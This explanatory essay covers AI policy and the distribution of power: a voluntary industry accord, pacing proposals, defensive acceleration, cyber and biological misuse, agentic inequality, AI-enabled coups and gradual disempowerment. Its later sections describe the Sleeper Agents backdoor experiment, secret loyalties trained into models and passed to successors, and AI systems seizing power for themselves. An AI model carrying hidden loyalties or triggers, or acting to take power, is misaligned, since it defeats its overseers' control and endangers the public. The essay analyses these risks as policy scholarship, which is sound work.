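President Trump rejects the idea that government should hold the industry back. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed an accord that asks companies to control their models' dangerous abilities and to let an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check those controls. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up Trump's terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. His administration had called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the fear that China would overtake the United States is probably the most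 common objection to slowing down. Amodei shares some of that fear, and wants to keep export controls on chips while the two countries talk.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also signed the accord. In January, before the pacing proposals, he had argued on the podcast No Priors that talk of catastrophe discourages the investment that would make AI safer, and that company leaders who ask governments for regulation have a conflict of interest. That is a fair concern about Amodei, whose company might gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Huang has a conflict of interest too, since a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales.

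According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would reduce misuse but would not stop recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies.

Others object that the proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes that models reach the dangerous level six generations after self-improvement takes off. Anthropic's rule of a 14-day wait for each generation would then add only 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months,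 which is roughly the extra time that Amodei himself says would make a large difference.

Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Embedded evaluators could check both if they are allowed to publish what they see. An industry-wide limit would also need a common measure of progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Pachocki suggested laboratories use perplexity, the measure of text prediction behind OpenAI's pretraining loss figures. Because perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

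### Speeding up defence first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather change the order in which technologies arrive. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", where *d* stands for defensive, decentralised or differential and *acc* for acceleration. People would speed up technologies that protect without making attacks easier, such as better ventilation against airborne diseases, early detection of outbreaks, and software that a computer can prove free of certain flaws. Better protection gives slow institutions more time, because an outbreak or an attack does less damage while they decide what to do.

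This can begin without persuading rivals or governments to hold back. But it takes time, and Buterin accepted in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) that defences might not be ready if AI surpassed people within a few years. He therefore added legal liability for harm to his proposals. If that proved too little, he would consider a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, a much stronger emergency measure than a 14-day wait.

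Project Glasswing partly tested the idea by giving defenders a powerful model before the public could use it. The model found flaws quickly, but people have yet to confirm or repair most of those in open-source software. Defenders are also at a disadvantage because a maintainer's fix protects only the users who install it, and an attacker needs just one who hasn't. Anthropic now works with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort and process reports, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Funding maintainers' time might protect more users than another model that finds flaws.

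## Who gains power and who loses it

Power can mean being able to do something, such as diagnose an illness or break into a computer, or getting one's way when other people want something else. AI agents could make a person more able to do things but less able to get their way, which partly explains why people disagree sharply about who will gain from them. Some expect ordinary people to gain power. Others expect the few who want to do great harm to gain it, the companies and governments that already have a lot of it to gain more, or humans to lose it altogether. Several of these could happen at once in different parts of society.

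### When expertise becomes cheap

Rich people owe much of their advantage to other people's expertise. A wealthy family can pay a tax adviser, a private tutor and a good lawyer, and its children learn early how to deal with a bank or a university. Crawford expects AI to make such services affordable for almost everyone. He compares the change to the spread of machine power. The average American uses about 10 kilowatts, and a labourer's muscles produce about 100 watts, so each American has the equivalent of 100 servants working day and night. He calculates from the growth in installed AI chips that the United States could add 100 assistants for mental work per person by about 2037.

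That figure is an average, so it doesn't show who will get the assistants. Much of the energy in the comparison runs factories, lorries and offices, and most of the assistants could likewise work for a few companies.

Trials of earlier AI tools partly support Crawford. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support staff whose employer introduced an AI assistant. Staff with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners improved the most, and the most experienced staff hardly at all. Sharp and colleagues cite several similar results but doubt they will apply to agents. A beginner with an assistant still does the job and gets paid, whereas an agent might do the whole job for the employer. The Kenyan trial, in which AI advice helped strong businesses and hurt struggling ones, also suggests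 that cheap expertise is worth more to people who can already tell good advice from bad.

Agents may help poorer people most by dealing with officials for them. Paperwork deters people with little time and money more than it deters others, and an agent can fill in forms and look for benefits its user never knew about. But Sharp and colleagues warn that if public services start to assume everyone has an agent, people without one will be worse off than they are now.

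Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, is more interested in what people could do together. In his paper *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which Clark quotes, he describes AI as "a pool of resources, not a creature", made up of many models that people copy and combine into thousands of different roles. He rejects the idea that AI is a single being that people must either control or obey. He points out that institutions already divide up planning, deciding, doing and checking, which lets them achieve things that none of their members fully understands, such as sending a spacecraft to the Moon.

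Suppose a coastal town wants protection from floods. Under Drexler's scheme, several competing models would draw up plans and criticise each other's. Other systems would explain the drawbacks to the councillors, who would choose a plan. Specialised agents, each with its own budget and authority only for a limited task such as ordering pumps, would then carry it out. Further systems would measure the results so that the council could revise the plan or its goals. The town could use agents it didn't fully trust, because none of them would be in charge.

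Clark thinks building such institutions is one of the best defences against disempowerment, people's loss of influence over the institutions that shape their lives. But the scheme depends on its parts being independent. If the planner and the critic are copies of one model, they may miss the same flaw or hide each other's mistakes, which is why Crawford wants many different models in use. The councillors would also be choosing among plans they couldn't have drawn up, on the advice of systems they can't easily check. The method could also serve bad aims, such as organising a police state's surveillance.

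### More people able to do great harm

When AI agents make expertise easy to get, people who want to hurt others can get it too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and that they can't uninvent a technology once it exists.

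His main example is a world of "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the imagined world, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government might ban nuclear physics, but eventually somebody would leak the secret or rediscover it abroad, and the government could not confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries. Some people would then blow up cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

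Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, and no institution can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it's true.

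Agents matter here because they could increase the number of people able to cause a disaster. If *n* people have the ability, each has a probability *q* of causing a disaster in a given year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one disaster that year is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each capable person has a 1 in 10,000 chance (*q*) of making an attempt in a given year, then with 1,000 such people the chance of at least one attempt that year is about 10%. With 100,000, at least one attempt is almost certain, even though nobody has become more malicious. The table also includes defences that stop some of the attempts.

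| People able to cause a disaster | No defence | Defences stop 90% | Defences stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% a year | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 9.5% |

Defences that stop 99% of attempts offset a hundredfold increase in capable people. If attackers imitate each other, disasters will cluster, with more years that have none and some that have several. The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows *q*, the chance that a capable person attempts a disaster in a given year. If *q* were 1 in 10 million, even 100,000 capable people facing no defences would cause a disaster in only about 1% of years.

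Amodei gives a reason to expect *q* to rise along with *n*. Today, someone who could make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, so the ability and the motive rarely occur in the same person. Exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. Amodei fears that an AI system could guide people who have the motive but not the skill or discipline. In mid-2025, Anthropic's tests suggested that its models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas.

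Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection. Most violent loners may lack the patience for months of careful work, even with guidance, and a disease could infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular people. He calls this flimsy protection because motives change and terrorist groups have shown great patience. Even so, *n* should count only people who would see such a project through, and they may be a tiny share of those with access to an agent.

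One partial defence, which Bostrom suggests, is for a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a machine for it. The industry is far from that today. In a test Amodei cites, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. Another partial defence is for AI companies to filter what their models write. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons add close to 5% to the cost of running some of its models, and Amodei worries that competitors will leave out such filters to save money.

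Bostrom thinks full protection would require much stronger global governance and the ability to watch everyone in the world in real time. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. A government that could watch everyone would also be dangerous, because the surveillance meant to stop a few malicious individuals could give enormous power to a small group of officials.

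### Computer attacks with AI

Computer security is the best place to test these fears, because many attackers already have cheap agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that such attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers use programs that direct agents to search a network for weaknesses. Security testers originally built these programs for authorised checks, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the security firm Infrawatch found such programs on 8,105 computers, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

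Even the attackers have trouble keeping up. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, which draws on a Reuters report, describes a US company that contacted its attackers to give in to their demands. The attackers asked the company to wait until they had capacity.

The NCSC's other findings are more reassuring. The attackers used no new weaknesses, and a typical attacker could already get the tools their agents used. The agency concluded that ordinary good practice, such as replacing default passwords, closing services that needn't be public, and limiting how many requests one account can make, could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Agents also search so noisily that defenders can easily detect them, at least for now. In the table's terms, it seems that defences could stop a very large share of attempts against computers.

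Many organisations haven't put those defences in place. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or a flaw in a public-facing program, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. That year, before the autumn rise, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and classed 80 as nationally significant. Organisations used to get away with poor security because few attackers had time to look closely. Within minutes, an agent can find a forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

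Defenders can't use agents as freely as attackers do. An attacker loses nothing if an agent crashes the victim's computers, but a hospital that lets an agent change its live systems might interrupt treatment. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, says the obstacle is usually organisational politics, not technology. He expects automated defence to struggle to keep up unless organisations approach it differently. Hurried defence also causes damage. TechRadar attributes a series of autumn outages, including some in banking and US air traffic control, mainly to organisations rushing out updates.

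So far, though, lone individuals don't seem to have gained the most. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC expects states such as Russia and China to remain the greatest threat. In its own review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals. Agents have mostly increased the number of familiar kinds of attempted attack. This is fairly reassuring about computer security but much weaker evidence about biology, because an office can restore its files from a backup, while one successful release of an engineered disease could kill millions of people.

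### More capable and weaker at once

When people compete for something, each of them gains only by improving more than the others. In a simple model of a contest, such as a lawsuit, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort:

P = a / (a + b)

Suppose each side's chance of winning a legal case equals its share of the total effort put into it. A tenant who can put in one unit of effort against a landlord's four has a 20% chance. If agents triple what she can do and multiply what the landlord can do by ten, she has three units against 40, and her chance falls to 7%. She is then more likely to lose her home, even though agents help her understand her lease, find more precedents and write better letters.

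In a dispute over a single lease, extra effort eventually stops helping because there are only so many documents and arguments. If effort beyond ten units makes no difference, the tenant has three units against ten, and her chance of winning rises to 23%. Cheap agents should therefore help the weaker side in small disputes with clear rules, and hurt it in contests where more effort nearly always helps, such as lobbying or financial trading.

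Many uses of agents don't involve competition. A patient who understands her diagnosis loses nothing when other patients understand theirs. But people may not notice when they are competing. In Anthropic's trial market, employees with weaker agents got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair as employees with stronger agents did.

### Access, quality and number of agents

Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and outcomes that arise when people differ in their access to agents, or in the quality and number of agents they have. Access depends on whether a product is sold in a person's country and whether that person has the money, language and skills to use it. Quality includes an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability and temperament, as well as the tools and data it can use. Temperament matters because an aggressive agent may be good at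 haggling but bad at customer service. A person with many agents can try several approaches to a problem at once, which Sharp and colleagues compare to directing a workforce rather than using a better tool.

Agents need computing power for as long as they work, so a thousand of them cost roughly a thousand times as much to run as one. Suppose an hour of an agent's work costs $2. A household that spends $20 a month gets ten hours, and a company that spends $2 million gets a million. If the price falls to 20 cents, the household gets 100 hours and the company gets ten million. Both can do much more than before, but the company still has 100,000 times as many hours.

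The gap in results will probably be smaller than the gap in hours, because the company may run out of useful work for its agents. Sharp and colleagues cite research showing that very similar agents increasingly repeat each other's work, and that several cheaper, varied agents can sometimes outperform one advanced agent. They also expect that a cheap, "good-enough" agent may serve for most everyday purposes where extra quality makes little difference.

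Large companies have other advantages that a falling price doesn't remove. A firm with good private data can build better agents, which attract more users, who supply more data. Companies that run payment systems, cloud services and big platforms can decide what other people's agents may do there. Users can avoid a model provider's control by running a model that anyone can download, but they then need their own chips and engineers. Sharp and colleagues also imagine governments letting companies export only weaker versions of their agents, much as the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips.

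Faster growth would make any lead more valuable. If an economy doubles every ten years, a country one year ahead of another on the same path is about 7% richer. If economies grew tenfold every year, the same lead would make it ten times as rich. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if wages shrink as a share of income, most of the gains will go to the owners of capital and land, and others will find it much harder to catch up by working. A company or country with a temporary lead could also use it to buy up scarce minerals and power sites, or to shape the rules in its favour.

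OpenAI's price cut for its personal agents suggests that competition spreads basic access. But the models that found the weaknesses in widely used cryptography in December were available only inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Ordinary customers may always have good agents but remain one stage behind the companies that sell them.

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which would entitle everyone to a useful agent. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society fairly distributes the things people need whatever their plans in life. A government could run such a service itself or subsidise private ones, though people might have no alternative if there were only one official provider. A guaranteed minimum would help most in contests like the tenant's small dispute, where extra effort stops helping beyond a certain point, but it would do little against a company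 that can always use more agents.

### Ruling with fewer people

On the night of 3 December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had got in and voted to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the lawmakers out. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out his orders, and any of them may refuse.

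Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could let people seize power without the cooperation of many others. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that armies and ministries later adopt. The model might then pass that loyalty on to successors it helped build. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design while everyone else relied on weaker ones.

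Amodei has the same fear. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies on their citizens, but these work partly because so many people would have to cooperate, and he worries about having too few "fingers on the button". He also wants democracies to lead in AI so that they can contain autocracies, but he admits that arming them for this adds to the danger that they will turn AI on their own citizens.

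Nobody has yet seized a country with AI agents, and armies still consist mostly of people, but building agents with hidden loyalties looks technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. However, the researchers had planted a simple trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could build a model able to plot over months.

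One objection is that the plotters' opponents would have AI too. Amodei replies that recursive self-improvement might let whoever is ahead extend their lead, and that autocracies could each repress their own people even if they were evenly matched. Another objection, raised in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, is that a leader who relied on AI to take power would have to trust it, because he couldn't easily use people to control it. A system with its own aims could then take power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead anyway and leave everyone worse off.

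Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the most capable models. The last proposal would stop any one group from having sole access to such a model, but it would also give thieves more places to steal one from.

### When institutions stop needing people

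People could also lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to run them. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and soldiers can refuse to shoot. If AI systems take over these roles one at a time, each change may benefit whoever makes it, but people as a whole still lose their leverage. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

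Firms would replace staff with agents whenever that was cheaper, because otherwise they would lose customers to competitors that did. As wages became a smaller share of income, ordinary people would buy a smaller share of what the economy produced, and firms would have less reason to make what those people wanted. Managers would also hand more decisions to agents, since waiting for people to decide would take too long.

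Governments depend on people for taxes and staff. Individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue. If a few AI companies provided most of the revenue and agents did most of the administration, a government could ignore a strike or a tax revolt much more safely than it can today.

Oil-rich states are the nearest comparison, because they too can fund themselves without taxing their citizens heavily. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect in general. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive when a state needs its citizens'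 money less. But oil states still need people as soldiers and officials. If AI agents filled those jobs too, citizens could lose more power than this comparison suggests.

People could also lose influence over culture. Stories, customs and beliefs have so far spread only when people liked them enough to pass them on, which has worked against some of the most harmful ones. If AI systems write, select and recommend much of what people read and watch, ideas could spread with much less help from people. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI wrote about half of new articles on the web. It also found that people wrote most of the articles Google showed to searchers, so AI's share of readers was much smaller than its share of writing.

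Kulveit and colleagues think these losses would reinforce each other. People who lose bargaining power at work normally turn to the government, but a government that relied on AI companies for revenue would have less reason to help. AI-written media might also persuade people that nothing was wrong. In the worst case, they write in a passage Crawford quotes, people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

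Crawford replies that people would act as humanity's board of directors, setting goals, overseeing the systems and replacing those that did badly. He answers the worry that an AI-run world would be too complex to understand by arguing that most people already can't understand the law, and that AI can explain it to those who can't afford a lawyer. One system can also check another's work very cheaply.

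This answers the problem of complexity well, but the problem of competition less well. Careful oversight takes time, and a firm that insists on it may lose to one that doesn't. OpenAI's engineers gave up most human review of their own product for that reason. Crawford accepts that the good outcome won't happen by itself. A real board also depends on what its managers choose to tell it.

Only people who own a lot could live on their assets instead of their earnings. The richest tenth of American households hold close to nine tenths of the shares that households own, so everyone else would depend on the government to redistribute income at a time when the government needed them less.

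Perhaps the best reply is that loyal agents would warn their users about what was happening and help them organise against it. That would differ from earlier economic changes, in which the people who lost out often couldn't see why or find each other. These efforts might still fail if each person and firm gained by handing over a little more, even though nearly all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

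The argument is still mostly a forecast. Overall employment hasn't fallen noticeably, and most firms that use AI have barely changed how they work. The predicted change has gone furthest inside the AI companies, where people can no longer read everything their agents produce.

### What tips the balance

Cheap, capable agents help a tenant in a dispute with her landlord, but they also increase the number of people who could cause a disaster. Companies can reduce that danger by giving vetted users their most capable models first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, but this gives those users a head start on everyone else.

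How much access to AI agents is safe depends on how well people can defend themselves against misuse. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all attacks, governments have little reason to restrict agents or monitor everyone who uses them. Amodei thinks defence could be made to keep up with attack in computer security, but that the balance is much worse in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment must be organised on a huge scale. Better air filters and faster vaccines would therefore protect civil liberties as well as health, because they would weaken the case for surveillance.

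Lawmakers can keep some institutions dependent on people even when agents would be cheaper, for example by requiring human soldiers in the chain of command or human judges in criminal trials. Such rules take more time and money, and they protect people only if the person in the role can really refuse. An officer who approves a thousand targets a day on a computer's advice provides little check.

Who gains power also depends on whom agents obey. An agent that does whatever its owner wants will do so for a dictator too. One that refuses illegal orders could do what the South Korean commander did, but a government can change the law, and somebody at an AI company has to decide which orders the agent will refuse. Giving agents more freedom to judge for themselves might protect people from a bad ruler, but it would also leave fewer ways to stop the agents if their judgment was wrong. Whom an agent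 obeys also matters in ordinary life. If the tenant's agent comes free with the platform where her landlord advertises, she has reason to ask whether it works for her or for the landlord.
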